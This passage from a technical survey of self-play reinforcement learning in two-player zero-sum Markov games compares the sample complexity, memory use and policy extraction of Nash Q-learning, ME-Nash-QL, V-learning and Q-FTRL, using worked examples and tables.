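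2. Refit the model to the data, with an extra term that favours models in which players could gain by deviating from that equilibrium.
3. Compute each player's best response in the new model, with the other player's policy held fixed.
4. Play one episode with the equilibrium and one with each player's best response, and add all of them to the data.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the extra term in effect rewards a large duality gap. The equilibrium has a gap of zero in the old model, so the refit searches for a model that fits the data almost as well but in which the equilibrium is exploitable. The learner then tests this possibility by playing the best responses. If deviating does improve the deviating player's return, the learner has found a flaw in its policies. Otherwise, the new data are evidence against the model that predicted the improvement.

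Yang and colleagues assume that the true transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known ones, with unknown weights at each step. The regret is then of order d·√(H³T), where T counts rounds of model fitting, not samples. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes on the order of d²H³/ε² episodes. The theorem also assumes the learner solves each fitting problem exactly, which is hard to ensure with a neural network.

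The bound does not grow with the number of actions and grows only logarithmically with the number of states, but this is an advantage only if d is small. A model that can represent every possible transition table at a step needs at least SAB(S − 1) free weights, which makes d² at least of order S⁴A²B². For a game that fits in a table, Nash-VI therefore has a much better guarantee.

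## Model-free self-play with optimistic Q-learning

Nash-VI estimates every transition probability, which takes S²ABH numbers, and solves the whole estimated game again before each episode. A model-free method avoids both steps by keeping only value estimates and, as in minimax Q-learning, updating only the entries just visited in play. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) combines this kind of update with upper and lower tables and the CCE step to obtain optimistic Nash Q-learning.

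The learning rate and the bonus come from single-player work. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) proved that Q-learning with an exploration bonus has regret of order √(H⁴SAT), or √(H³SAT) if the bonus uses an estimate of the variance. The best possible order is √(H²SAT). Before that, the only comparable guarantee for a model-free learner without a simulator was for delayed Q-learning, whose regret grew like T^(4/5). This corresponds to 1/ε⁵ samples, compared with 1/ε² for Q-learning with a bonus.

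### The algorithm

Every upper entry Q⁺ starts at H, every lower entry Q⁻ starts at 0, and the joint policy π in each state starts uniform. At each step of an episode, in state s, the learner does the following:

1. Draw a pair of actions (a, b) from π, play it, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Add one to the visit count t of this entry, and set the learning rate α = (H + 1)/(H + t) and the bonus β = c·√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι a logarithmic factor.
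3. Replace Q⁺(s, a, b) with (1 − α)·Q⁺(s, a, b) + α·(r + V⁺(s′) + β), and Q⁻(s, a, b) with (1 − α)·Q⁻(s, a, b) + α·(r + V⁻(s′) − β).
4. Compute a CCE of the two tables at s, which becomes the new π there.
5. Set V⁺(s) and V⁻(s) to the averages of Q⁺ and Q⁻ under the new π.

This requires one linear program per step played, or H per episode, whereas Nash-VI solves S·H per episode. However, the table holds an average of old targets that the learner cannot recompute when its value estimates improve.

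In the running example, the pair (a1, b1) at step 1 pays 0 and leads to x, whose value is 1/2. Suppose the players have chosen it three times, and that V⁺(x) was 1, then 0.8, then 0.6 on those occasions. With H = 2 the three learning rates are 1, 3/4 and 3/5. The first target enters with full weight, which erases the starting value, and the next two updates shrink its weight to 1 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 0.1. The second target ends up with 3/4 × 2/5 = 0.3 and the third with 0.6. Without the bonus, Q⁺ for this pair is therefore

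0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.70

Weighting the three visits equally would give 0.80. Nash-VI would give 0.60, because it stores the transition to x and uses the current value of x. With an illustrative bonus of 0.2/√t, the upper entry is 0.83. If V⁻(x) was 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on the three visits, Q⁻ is 0.17 after subtracting the same bonus.

### Why recent targets need more weight

Early targets use early estimates of the next state's value, which are often still close to their starting value of H. Later targets use better estimates, and the rate (H + 1)/(H + t) gives them more weight, with a stronger effect in longer games. After many visits, the weight of the i-th target grows roughly like i^H, so for H = 10 the latest tenth of the visits carries about 69% of the weight.

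The choice matters because errors pass backwards from step to step. An error in V⁺ at step h + 1 enters a target at step h and affects the entry at every later visit, with a weight that shrinks as newer targets arrive. For H = 2, the first target has weight 1 after one visit, then 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, and these weights add up to 1.5. In general, a target's weights add up to 1 + 1/H. The total error at step h is therefore at most 1 + 1/H times the total error at step h + 1, plus bonuses and noise, and over H steps this factor compounds to less than e.

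With equal averaging, the learning rate is 1/t, so the first target's weight is 1 after one visit, 1/2 after two, 1/3 after three, and so on. The sum of these weights grows without bound and reaches about 7.5 after 1,000 visits. Multiplying by such a factor at each of the H steps gives a factor exponential in H.

Equal weights slow the algorithm itself, not just weaken the proof. An example is a corridor of 20 steps in which neither player has a choice, every reward is 0, there are no bonuses, and every value starts at 20. The last state's value is correct after one episode, but the state before it has one target of 20 in its average, the state before that has several wrong targets, and so on back to the start. With equal weights, the start state's estimate takes nearly 200 million episodes to fall from 20 to 10, and each further step in the corridor multiplies that number by about e. With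 the rate (H + 1)/(H + t), the same fall takes 32 episodes, and after 100 the estimate is below 0.01.

Favouring recent targets also makes the average noisier, which explains the size of the bonus. After t visits, the squared weights sum to at most 2H/t, compared with 1/t for equal weights, so the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over t/H visits. Since next-state values can vary by as much as H, the noise is of order H·√(H/t) = √(H³/t).

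### The guarantee

Bai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V⁺ and V⁻ always bound the equilibrium value from above and below, and that the average gap between them at the start state after K episodes is of order √(H⁵SAB/K), up to a logarithmic factor. The bonuses add up as they do for Nash-VI, but each is of order √(H³/t), so their total over K episodes is at most of order √(H³)·√(HSAB·T) = √(H⁵SAB·K). Dividing by K gives the average gap, so reaching a gap of ε takes of order H⁵SAB/ε² episodes.

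This bound is linear in S because each sample enters the table only once. When the players reach s′, the learner uses its value V⁺(s′) from before the visit, which depends only on earlier data. The new draw is therefore independent of that value, and the bonus has to cover the noise for only one function at a time. VI-ULCB and Nash-VI reuse old draws on values that depend on them, which is why their bounds contain S² terms. The bound for optimistic Nash Q-learning is smaller than Nash-VI's once S exceeds about H²/ε.

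The gap between V⁺ and V⁻ has a weaker meaning here than in Nash-VI, where V⁺ bounds what a best response earns against the min-player's current policy. In Q-learning, V⁺ combines targets from many episodes, and the min-player's policy at the next step may have differed between them. Q⁺ is an upper bound on what a best response earns against a min-player that picks one of those past visits at random, with the weights above, and then plays the policy it used at that time. Bai and colleagues therefore output a nested mixture of past policies, which they call a certified policy, and H⁵SAB/ε² episodes suffice for a pair of certified policies to be an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The mixture depends on the history of play, so it is not a Markov policy, and the learner must store its policies from every episode.

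### Splitting the next value into a reference and a remainder

The leading term is H² times larger than Nash-VI's. A Bernstein bonus would remove one factor of H, as it does for Nash-VI and as Jin and colleagues showed for a single player. The other comes from the learning rate, which in effect uses only the latest 1/H of the data.

Old data are a problem only because V⁺ has changed since the learner collected them. If V⁺ had never changed, the learner could average over all t visits. Reference-advantage decomposition, which Zhang, Zhou and Ji introduced for a single player in 2020, exploits this by writing

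V⁺ = V_ref + (V⁺ − V_ref)

where V_ref is an estimate of the value that the learner fixes once it is accurate enough. The learner averages V_ref over all visits and only the remainder over recent ones. As in the variance reduction of Sidford and colleagues, the remainder is small, so its average has little noise.

Suppose H = 100 and an entry has 10,000 visits. The next-state value can have a standard deviation of up to 50, so an average over the latest 100 visits can be off by about 50/√100 = 5. If the reference is within 0.01 of the current value, averaging the reference over all 10,000 visits gives an error of about 0.5, and the remainder adds less than 0.001. Without the decomposition, reducing the error tenfold would take a hundred times as many visits, so the decomposition saves a factor of H in the number of visits.

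Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, applied the technique to games and proved a bound of H³SAB/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Theirs was the first model-free method for these games to match the lower bound's dependence on H, S and ε, though its bound has a factor of AB where the lower bound has A + B.

The algorithm replaces the learning rate with stages. For each entry, the first stage lasts H visits and each later one is longer by a factor of 1 + 1/H, rounded down, so for H = 2 the stages last 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 visits. The learner updates the entry only at the end of a stage, using an equally weighted average over that stage. Each target affects the entry throughout the next stage, which is at most 1 + 1/H times as long, so errors are multiplied by the same factor as before when they pass backwards.

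At the end of a stage, the learner computes two new upper estimates, one from the ordinary targets and one from the decomposition. The new Q⁺ is the minimum of these two estimates and the old entry, so it never increases. Similarly, the new Q⁻ is the maximum of two new lower estimates and its old entry.

### Choosing the reference in a game

For a single player, the latest V⁺ is the best reference. If no entry of Q⁺ ever increases, the largest entry in a state never increases either, so the latest V⁺ is also the smallest so far.

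This fails in a game, because V⁺ is an average under a CCE, and the CCE can shift its weight to a different pair of actions. Take a state at the last step where only the min-player has a choice. Action b1 pays 0.40 and b2 pays 0.70, but the learner has tried b2 much less often:

| | Q⁻ and Q⁺ for b1 | Q⁻ and Q⁺ for b2 | Min-player's choice | V⁻ | V⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a visit | 0.27 and 0.53 | 0.28 and 1 | b1 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
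| After a visit | 0.29 and 0.51 | 0.28 and 1 | b2 | 0.28 | 1 |

The visit to b1 improved both of its estimates, but V⁺ almost doubled because the min-player follows the lower table, where b2 now looks better, and the upper estimate for b2 is still poor. A reference taken now would be off by 0.60.

Feng and colleagues avoid this with a min-gap rule. For every state and step, the learner records the pair V⁺ and V⁻ with the smallest difference so far, here 0.53 and 0.27. When the state has had N₀ visits at that step, the learner fixes the recorded pair as the reference.

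The rule works because large gaps are rare. Feng and colleagues show that, at any one step, the gap at the visited state exceeds β in at most on the order of H⁵SAB/β² episodes, however long the learner plays. If N₀ is larger than this, at least one of the N₀ visits had a gap of β or less. The equilibrium value lies between V⁻ and V⁺, so both recorded values are within β of it.

Choosing β of order 1/H makes N₀ of order H⁷SAB visits for each state and step. N₀ does not depend on ε, so it is not part of the leading term, but it contributes to the very large burn-in, which is of order S⁶A⁴B⁴H²⁸ samples.

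### Settling the reference early

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2024) introduces ME-Nash-QL (Memory-Efficient Nash Q-Learning). The algorithm returns to the learning rate (H + 1)/(H + t), updates at every visit, and keeps both the ordinary and the decomposed estimates. It differs from the method of Feng and colleagues mainly in how it treats V⁺, V⁻ and the reference.

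After computing the CCE, ME-Nash-QL sets V⁺ to the smaller of the new average and the old V⁺, and V⁻ to the larger of the new average and the old V⁻. The bounds therefore never loosen, and the learner does not need to store the best pair. While V⁺ − V⁻ exceeds 1 in a state, the reference follows the current values. When the difference first falls to 1 or less, the learner updates the reference once more and then fixes it permanently.

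A threshold of 1 is tight enough, though it is much looser than 1/H. The fixed reference stays within 2 of the current value, so averaging their difference over the latest t/H visits leaves an error of order √(H/t). By the law of total variance, the variances of the reference add up to about H² over an episode, or H per step on average, so its error is also of order √(H/t). A tighter threshold would reduce only the first error, leaving the total at the same order. A threshold of 1 is also reached much sooner, since the players visit states with a gap above 1 in at most order H⁶SAB steps over all of training.

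The resulting bound is of order

H³SAB/ε² + H⁶SAB/ε

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Its leading term is the same as for Nash-VI, and both terms are linear in S. The paper gives Go as a case where this matters, because Nash-VI's burn-in grows like S³. It sets S to 2³⁶¹, which is too low, since each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white. Even with that figure, any bound proportional to S·A·B exceeds 10¹¹³ samples, so none of these guarantees is of practical use for Go.

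The methods differ more clearly in memory:

| Method | Episodes, leading term | Memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI | H³SAB/ε² | S²ABH | Markov policies |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | SABT | mixtures of past policies |
| Feng and colleagues | H³SAB/ε² | SA²B²H² | mixtures of past policies |
| ME-Nash-QL | H³SAB/ε² | SABH | Markov policies |

Optimistic Nash Q-learning needs memory that grows with T because its output uses the policies from every episode. Feng and colleagues slow this growth by dividing learning into stages. A policy changes only when a stage ends, and the number of stages grows logarithmically with the number of visits. ME-Nash-QL stores no past policies and needs only a fixed number of quantities for each table entry, which is the least that any method with a full Q-table can use.

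The main texts of all three papers contain theorems and proofs but no experiments. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the order in the table might change at the number of episodes a real learner plays.

The claim that ME-Nash-QL outputs a safe Markov policy also depends on a proof step that does not match the algorithm. The output is the pair of marginal policies from the episode with the smallest V⁺ − V⁻ at the start state, so V⁺ has to bound what a best response earns against the min-player's policy in that same episode. The proof derives this bound from the CCE inequalities by treating V⁺ as the average of Q⁺ under the current CCE. The algorithm instead sets V⁺ to the smaller of that average and its old value, and other steps of the proof rely on this minimum to keep V⁺ from rising.

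In the state with b1 and b2, ME-Nash-QL would keep V⁺ at 0.53 and raise V⁻ to 0.28 after the visit, while the min-player switches to b2 and gives up 0.70. The equilibrium value, 0.40, still lies between the two bounds, but they differ by only 0.25, and the true duality gap of the current policies in that state is 0.30. The bounds therefore remain valid for the value of the game, but the difference between them does not bound the policies' duality gap. A different argument may still prove the theorem. The algorithms of Bai and colleagues and Feng and colleagues output mixtures that do not depend on this step, but they require the learner to store past policies.

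## V-learning and Q-FTRL: paying for A+B instead of AB

All the self-play methods described so far keep at least one number for every pair of actions in every state, and they learn about a pair only by playing it. If each player has 100 actions, a state has 10,000 pairs. The lower bound grows only with A + B, which is 200 in this case.

To choose well, the max-player needs only the expected payoff of each of its A actions against the min-player's current mixed strategy, not the whole payoff matrix. If that strategy never changed, the max-player could estimate these A averages by trying each action repeatedly, and the number of samples would not depend on B. But the min-player is also learning, so its strategy keeps changing and old estimates go out of date. Each player therefore needs a learning rule that works however the opponent behaves.

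### Follow-the-Regularized-Leader

This is the adversarial bandit problem. In each round, the learner chooses a probability distribution over its A actions, and an adversary sets a loss between 0 and 1 for each action. The learner then draws an action and sees only that action's loss. Its regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. This regret concerns one player, unlike the Nash regret.

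If both players of a matrix game M have low regret, they have nearly solved the game. Suppose they play for T rounds, and let μ̄ and ν̄ be the averages of the mixes they used and u the average expected payoff. Then

max-player's regret per round = max over a of M(a, ν̄) − u

min-player's regret per round = u − min over b of M(μ̄, b)

Adding the two lines cancels u and leaves the duality gap of the pair (μ̄, ν̄). The average policies therefore approach equilibrium as the regrets per round shrink, even if the policies in individual rounds do not.

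Always playing the action with the least past loss does not give low regret, because an opponent can predict that action and punish it. Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (FTRL) adds a penalty for straying from the uniform distribution, which keeps the learner unpredictable. When the penalty is the relative entropy, the solution is an exponential-weights formula:

μ(a) is proportional to exp(−η·L(a))

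Here L(a) is the total estimated loss of action a so far, and the learning rate η sets how quickly the learner reacts.

The learner observes only the loss of the action it played but needs a loss estimate for every action. Importance weighting divides the observed loss by the probability of playing that action and sets the estimates for all other actions to 0. An action with loss 0.8 and probability 0.1 gets an estimate of 8 in one round out of ten on average and 0 in the others, so its expected estimate is 0.8.

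Take the max-player in the start state of the running example, and suppose that it already knows the values of x and y. The payoffs, including the value of the next state, lie between 0 and H = 2, so (2 − payoff)/2 turns them into losses between 0 and 1. The min-player plays b2 twice, against which a1 has a payoff of 1/4 and a2 a payoff of 1. With η = 0.2, two rounds might go like this:

| Round | μ(a1), μ(a2) before | Action drawn | Loss | Estimate | L(a1), L(a2) | μ(a1), μ(a2) after |
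|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | a1 | 0.875 | 1.750 | 1.750, 0 | 0.413, 0.587 |
| 2 | 0.413, 0.587 | a2 | 0.500 | 0.852 | 1.750, 0.852 | 0.455, 0.545 |

In round 2 the probability of a2 falls even though the max-player earns the highest payoff in the matrix. Each draw adds a loss only to the action drawn, so only the long-run totals are informative. If the min-player kept playing b2, the total loss would grow by an average of 0.875 per round for a1 and 0.5 for a2, so the max-player would move towards a2.

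The standard regret bound for FTRL has two parts:

regret ≤ (log A)/η + (η/2) · Σ over rounds of Σₐ μ(a)·(estimate for a)²

The first part is the regret from starting at the uniform distribution, and the second is the regret from reacting to noisy estimates. The learner draws action a with probability μ(a), in which case the squared estimate is loss²/μ(a)². Each action's expected contribution to the inner sum is μ(a)·μ(a)·loss²/μ(a)² = loss², which is at most 1, so the sum over the A actions is at most A in expectation. The regret after T rounds is at most (log A)/η + ηAT/2, and the best choice of η makes this √(2AT·log A).

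This argument does not depend on B, the number of min-player actions, because the min-player's choice affects the max-player only through A losses, one for each of the max-player's own actions.

### V-learning

Bai and colleagues introduced V-learning in the same 2020 paper as optimistic Nash Q-learning. It places a separate FTRL learner in every state at every step and replaces the Q-table with a table of state values. Each value starts at the largest possible total. When the max-player is in state s, it does the following:

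1. Draw an action a from its own policy μ for s, play it, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Add one to the visit count t of s, and set the learning rate α = (H + 1)/(H + t) and the bonus β.
3. Replace V⁺(s) with (1 − α)·V⁺(s) + α·(r + V⁺(s′) + β), capped at the largest possible total.
4. Compute the loss (H − r − V⁺(s′))/H, and divide it by μ(a) plus a small number η to get the estimate for a. The estimate for every other action is 0.
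5. Replace L(a) with (1 − α)·L(a) + α·(estimate for a) for each of its own actions, and set the new policy proportional to exp(−(η/α)·L(a)).

The min-player runs a symmetric algorithm, with a lower value V⁻, a subtracted bonus and the loss (r + V⁻(s′))/H. Adding η in step 4 makes the estimates slightly too low, but it prevents a single draw of a very unlikely action from changing the policy sharply. Dividing by α in step 5 gives the newest loss a weight of 1 and older losses smaller weights, so the policy follows the usual exponential-weights formula with this weighted total of losses.

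None of the five steps uses the min-player's action. Each player needs only the state, its own action and its own reward, so the two can learn without exchanging information. Neither has to solve a linear program. For each state and step, two players with 100 actions each store a combined 202 values and loss totals, while optimistic Nash Q-learning stores 20,000 table entries.

A value in V-learning mixes the results of different action pairs. Suppose that the first two visits to the start state of the running example produce (a1, b2) and then (a2, b2), and that the bonus is 0.2/√t as before. The first visit gives a reward of 0 and leads to y. If V⁺(y) is 0.5 at that time, V⁺ for the start state becomes 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. The second visit gives a reward of 1/2 and leads to x. If V⁺(x) is 0.7, the new value is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.141) = 1.18. This value reflects how well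 the max-player has been doing with the actions it happened to take, and is not an estimate for either pair.

### Why a record of past play is enough

A player's past results can be turned into a value bound because FTRL has low regret. After t visits to a state, V⁺ is a weighted average of what the max-player received on each visit, plus bonuses. The FTRL learner uses the same weights, so its regret bound implies that no single action would have earned much more than this average against the min-player's mixes on those visits. The bonuses cover the difference, so V⁺ is an upper bound on what a best response earns against a min-player that repeats one of its past mixes, chosen at random with the same weights. In optimistic Nash Q-learning, the CCE inequalities provide the corresponding guarantee.

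The players also close the gap between their bounds without cooperating. Both learn from the same episodes, so they have the same visit counts and weights, and they average the same rewards. When we subtract V⁻ from V⁺, the rewards cancel, leaving the average gap at the next states plus the two players' bonuses. As in the earlier methods, the bonuses shrink as the number of visits grows, and so does the gap at the start state.

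The resulting guarantee applies to mixtures of past policies, which the next section explains how to play.

Each FTRL learner competes only with the best fixed action in its own state, under the current value estimates. Low regret against the best policy for the whole game would also lead to an equilibrium, by the same cancellation as in the matrix game. However, Bai and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such low regret against an arbitrary opponent unless a widely believed conjecture in cryptography is false. V-learning avoids this obstacle because it needs low regret only within each state.

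### The number of episodes, and two extra factors of H

Bai and colleagues prove that V-learning finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in on the order of H⁶S(A + B)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. It was the first method to match the lower bound's dependence on S, A and B. In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduce the bound to H⁵S·max(A, B)/ε² and show that any adversarial bandit algorithm with low regret under the fading weights can replace FTRL. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) uses a related update, online mirror descent, and needs H⁶S·max(A, B)/ε² episodes.

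The difference between H⁶ and H⁵ comes from the learning rate η. With fading weights, the first part of the FTRL bound becomes α·(log A)/η, where α is about H/t after many visits. Bai and colleagues set η = √(log A/(At)), so the first part is of order H·√(A/t) and the second only of order √(A/t). An η that is √H times larger makes both parts of order √(HA/t), which matches the regret bound that Jin and colleagues prove. Because the losses in step 4 range from 0 to 1, the bonus is H times the regret bound, or √(H³A/t) up to a logarithm.

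The bonuses add up as they do for optimistic Nash Q-learning, but over S·H state-step pairs instead of S·A·B·H table entries. Their total is of order √(H³A)·√(HS·T) = √(H⁵SAK), which gives H⁵SA/ε² episodes. The actions affect this total only through the size of the bonus, which depends on the number of the player's own actions but not the opponent's.

To match the lower bound of H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes, the bonus would have to be of order √(HA/t), which is smaller by a factor of H. Jin and colleagues trace the excess to two causes, each worth one factor of H in the number of episodes:

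- The learning rate (H + 1)/(H + t) favours recent visits, which costs the same factor of H as in optimistic Nash Q-learning.
- The regret bound allows for losses that vary across the full range H at every step, which the law of total variance rules out.

The leading term for Nash-VI is H³SAB/ε², so V-learning has the smaller bound only if min(A, B) is larger than about H². In a game of ten steps, this requires each player to have more than about 100 actions.

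### Q-FTRL: finishing each step before the one before it

With a simulator, a learner can avoid both extra factors. Li and colleagues do this with Q-FTRL, which works backward from the last step and settles each step completely before moving to the previous one. At step h, every state already has final value estimates V̂ for step h + 1, one for each player. The players start from uniform policies and go through K rounds. In each round, each player does the following in every state s:

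1. For each of its own actions, draw the opponent's action from the opponent's current policy, and ask the simulator for one next state s′.
2. Compute q = r + V̂(s′) for each of its own actions.
3. Replace Q(s, a) with (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·q(s, a), where Q has one entry per own action.
4. Set its new policy proportional to exp(η·Q(s, a)).

After K rounds, the player estimates the value of s as the weighted average of its policies' payoffs across the rounds, plus a bonus. Its final policy in s is the weighted average of its K policies.

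Suppose the values of x and y in the running example are final and correct, and ignore the bonuses. In the first round at the start state, both players mix evenly. The max-player's call for a1 might sample b1 and return q = 1/2, and its call for a2 might sample b2 and return q = 1. The max-player then increases the probability of a2. The min-player also makes two calls, one for b1 and one for b2. The round takes four calls, as many as the plug-in method needs to sample every pair once, so this example is too small to show any reduction. With three actions each, a round takes six calls instead of nine, and with 100 actions each it takes 200 instead of 10,000.

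The player samples all its own actions in every round, so it does not need importance weights. This is called full-information feedback, whereas V-learning uses bandit feedback. The regret then grows only logarithmically with A, but the total sample count still has a factor of A because each round takes A calls.

Q-FTRL avoids the first extra factor of H because the next-step values never change during the K rounds, so old samples do not go out of date. Its learning rate in round k is α = c·log K/(k − 1 + c·log K), for a constant c. With this rate, the first half of the rounds have almost no weight in the final average, and no round has weight above order (log K)/K. The final average is about as accurate as a plain average over K rounds, except for a logarithmic factor.

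### A regret bound that depends on the variance

Avoiding the second factor requires a sharper regret bound for FTRL. Adding the same constant to every action's loss does not change the exponential weights, so the regret should depend on how much the losses differ between actions, not on their size. But earlier bounds used the square of the largest loss, which can be H² in every round.

Li and colleagues prove a bound that replaces this square with Var, the variance of the losses when the player draws an action from its current policy. Var is small when the actions the player is likely to take all have about the same loss. The bound also has a term for the few early rounds in which the learning rate is too high, and this term is small. With the learning rates of Q-FTRL, the regret at one state and step is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

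(average of Var over the rounds + H)/√(KH)

The bonus has the same form but uses the variance of the observed values q in place of Var, so the player can compute it from its own samples. It is just large enough to make the value estimate optimistic.

Li and colleagues show that these variances add up to order H² over an episode. The H in the numerator also adds up to H² over the H steps. The total error is therefore of order H²/√(KH) = √(H³/K), which falls to ε after H³/ε² rounds. With the older bound, the best learning rate would give an error of order H/√K at each step, or H²/√K in total, so the players would need H⁴/ε² rounds.

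Each round makes A + B calls for every state at a given step, so the total is

K · S · H · (A + B), which is of order H⁴S(A + B)/ε² samples

up to logarithmic factors. This meets the lower bound. The guarantee holds for every ε up to H, so Q-FTRL has no burn-in, while the guarantee for the plug-in method requires ε to be at most √H.

Q-FTRL outputs Markov policies. When the players learn step h, their policies for all later steps are already fixed, so the K policies averaged in each state all share the same continuation. In V-learning, the policies for later steps keep changing during learning, so its output policies have to depend on the history.

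The logarithmic factors matter. The theorem requires K of order H³/ε² times the fourth power of a logarithm, while the plug-in method's bound has only a single logarithm. In a game with 1,000 states, 10 steps and 100 actions for each player, at 99% confidence, the fourth power exceeds 300,000 and the single logarithm is between 30 and 35. Q-FTRL's proven bound is therefore much larger than the plug-in method's, even though Q-FTRL makes 50 times fewer calls per round. Such powers often come from the proof and may overstate what the algorithm needs, but the theorem alone does not show that Q-FTRL is the better choice for a game of this size.

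### The gap that remains without a simulator

The table gives the leading terms in samples, so that methods with and without a simulator are comparable. The last column uses A + B for the lower bound and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Simulator | Samples | Factor above the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in method | yes | H⁴SAB/ε² | AB/(A + B) |
| Q-FTRL | yes | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | 1 |
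| Nash-VI | no | H⁴SAB/ε² | AB/(A + B) |
| V-learning, 2020 | no | H⁷S(A + B)/ε² | H³ |
| V-learning, 2021 | no | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | H² |

With a simulator, the problem is solved up to logarithmic factors. Without one, a learner has to choose between Nash-VI, whose bound has an extra factor of AB/(A + B), and V-learning, whose bound has an extra factor of H². With H = 10 and 20 actions for each player, the extra factor is 10 for Nash-VI and 100 for V-learning. With 1,000 actions each, it is 500 for Nash-VI and still 100 for V-learning.

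Q-FTRL does not carry over to self-play, because a learner that has to play from the start state cannot settle step h + 1 before step h. To collect data in a state at step h + 1, the players must reach it, which requires policies for all the earlier steps. In the running example, they could settle y only by repeatedly choosing different first actions. They could reserve a block of episodes for each step, but each episode would then yield one useful sample instead of H, and some states may be hard to reach under any policy.

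A visit in self-play also reveals the result of only one of the player's own actions, so the player has to use importance weights. The variance bound of Li and colleagues does not cover these weights. They list extending the bound to bandit feedback as an open problem, along with optimal learning without a simulator. Jin and colleagues suggest that a regret bound of this kind could remove one of V-learning's extra factors.

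The other extra factor comes from the fading weights. Feng and colleagues used the reference-advantage decomposition to remove it for Q-learning. The decomposition works for a Q-table because the next state always has the same distribution after a given pair of actions. V-learning has one value per state, and the distribution of the next state shifts whenever either player changes its policy. The decomposition's average over all visits and its average over recent visits would then involve two different mixtures of the opponent's past policies. The proof needs a single mixture, so the technique would need a new idea to work here.

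A related single-learner problem gives some sense of the difficulty. In *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) study an environment with fixed but unknown transitions, where an adversary can change the rewards in every episode and the learner sees all of them afterwards. Their variance-aware bonus gives regret with a leading term of order √(H³SAK), where S counts the states across all steps. This exceeds the order of the lower bound by a factor of √H. The same factor remains when the learner knows the transitions, so exploration is not its only source.

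No result from 2026 appears to reach H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes in self-play. In their monograph of November 2026, Chen and colleagues still cite V-learning as the method whose sample complexity without a simulator is linear in the number of actions, and they call its dependence on the horizon suboptimal. The regret bound that Yueh and colleagues prove for posterior sampling grows with √(AB). *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) and *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) analyse epoch V-learning, a variant that restarts the bandit learner in each state from a uniform policy every epoch. They address opponents that the learner does not control and do not improve the horizon dependence in self-play.

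## Extracting a policy and checking it

Optimistic Nash Q-learning and V-learning estimate the value of the game accurately, but the policies they play during learning may be easy to exploit. Suppose that in state x of the running example the min-player plays b1 on odd-numbered visits and b2 on even-numbered ones. Neither of the max-player's actions would have earned more than 1/2 per visit on average, which is consistent with the true value of x. But a max-player who knew the min-player's policy on each visit would win 1 every time.

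Liu and colleagues point out that the exploration policies of these model-free methods can be arbitrarily poor. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, note that V-learning has no regret guarantee during learning. The learner therefore has to build its final policy from the whole record of its training.

### Certified policies

Bai and colleagues give a procedure for doing this, and call the result a certified policy. After K episodes of optimistic Nash Q-learning, the max-player plays a new episode as follows:

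1. Draw an episode k uniformly at random from the K episodes in the record.
2. In the current state s, draw an action a from the policy that the max-player had for s in episode k, and observe the opponent's action b.
3. Let t be the number of times the players had visited the entry (s, a, b) at this step before episode k. Draw one of these t visits, using the learning-rate weights as probabilities, and replace k with the episode of that visit.
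4. Go to the next state and return to step 2.

For example, suppose that H = 2, the max-player draws episode 20, and the players choose a1 and b1 at step 1. If they had chosen this pair in episodes 4, 9 and 15, the weights of those episodes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The max-player draws one of the three with these probabilities, perhaps episode 15, and acts in x with its policy from that episode.

The update rule certifies this mixture because it uses the same weights. After t visits, each upper entry equals

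Q⁺(s, a, b) = Σᵢ pᵢ·(r + V⁺ᵢ(s′ᵢ) + βᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight of the ith visit, s′ᵢ is the state that followed it, and V⁺ᵢ is the upper value table at that time. Suppose that each V⁺ᵢ(s′ᵢ) bounds what a best response earns from s′ᵢ against the certified policy that the min-player would have had in that episode. Then the weighted sum bounds what it earns against a min-player that draws one of those policies with probabilities pᵢ. A max-player that could see the draw would earn the weighted average of the individual best-response values, and one that cannot see it earns no more. The bonuses βᵢ cover the randomness of the next states.

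In the earlier example, the weighted average of the V⁺(x) values was 0.70, so a best response earns at most 0.70 after (a1, b1). The CCE inequalities extend the bound from a state's entries to its value, and induction extends it back to step 1. An entry the players had never visited has Q⁺ = H, which bounds the payoff against any policy. Since the procedure starts from a uniformly drawn episode, the duality gap of the two certified policies is at most the average of V⁺ − V⁻ at the start state over all K episodes.

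V-learning needs a slightly different procedure because its values average over visits to a state, not to a pair of actions. The player redraws the episode after seeing the state and before acting, and does not need to know what the opponent did.

A certified policy is not Markov, because the max-player's behaviour in x depends on how the players reached x. They can reach it through (a1, b1) or (a2, b2), and these entries have different visit records.

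The player also has to keep its old policies. According to Jin and colleagues, storing them takes H·S·A·K numbers for a player with A actions. With 10 steps, 1,000 states, 10 actions and a million episodes, that is 100 billion numbers, compared with 100,000 for one Markov policy. Recording only the changes reduces the total to about 100 million, because each episode changes the policy in just one state per step, but the record still grows with every episode.

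### Mixing policies is not averaging them

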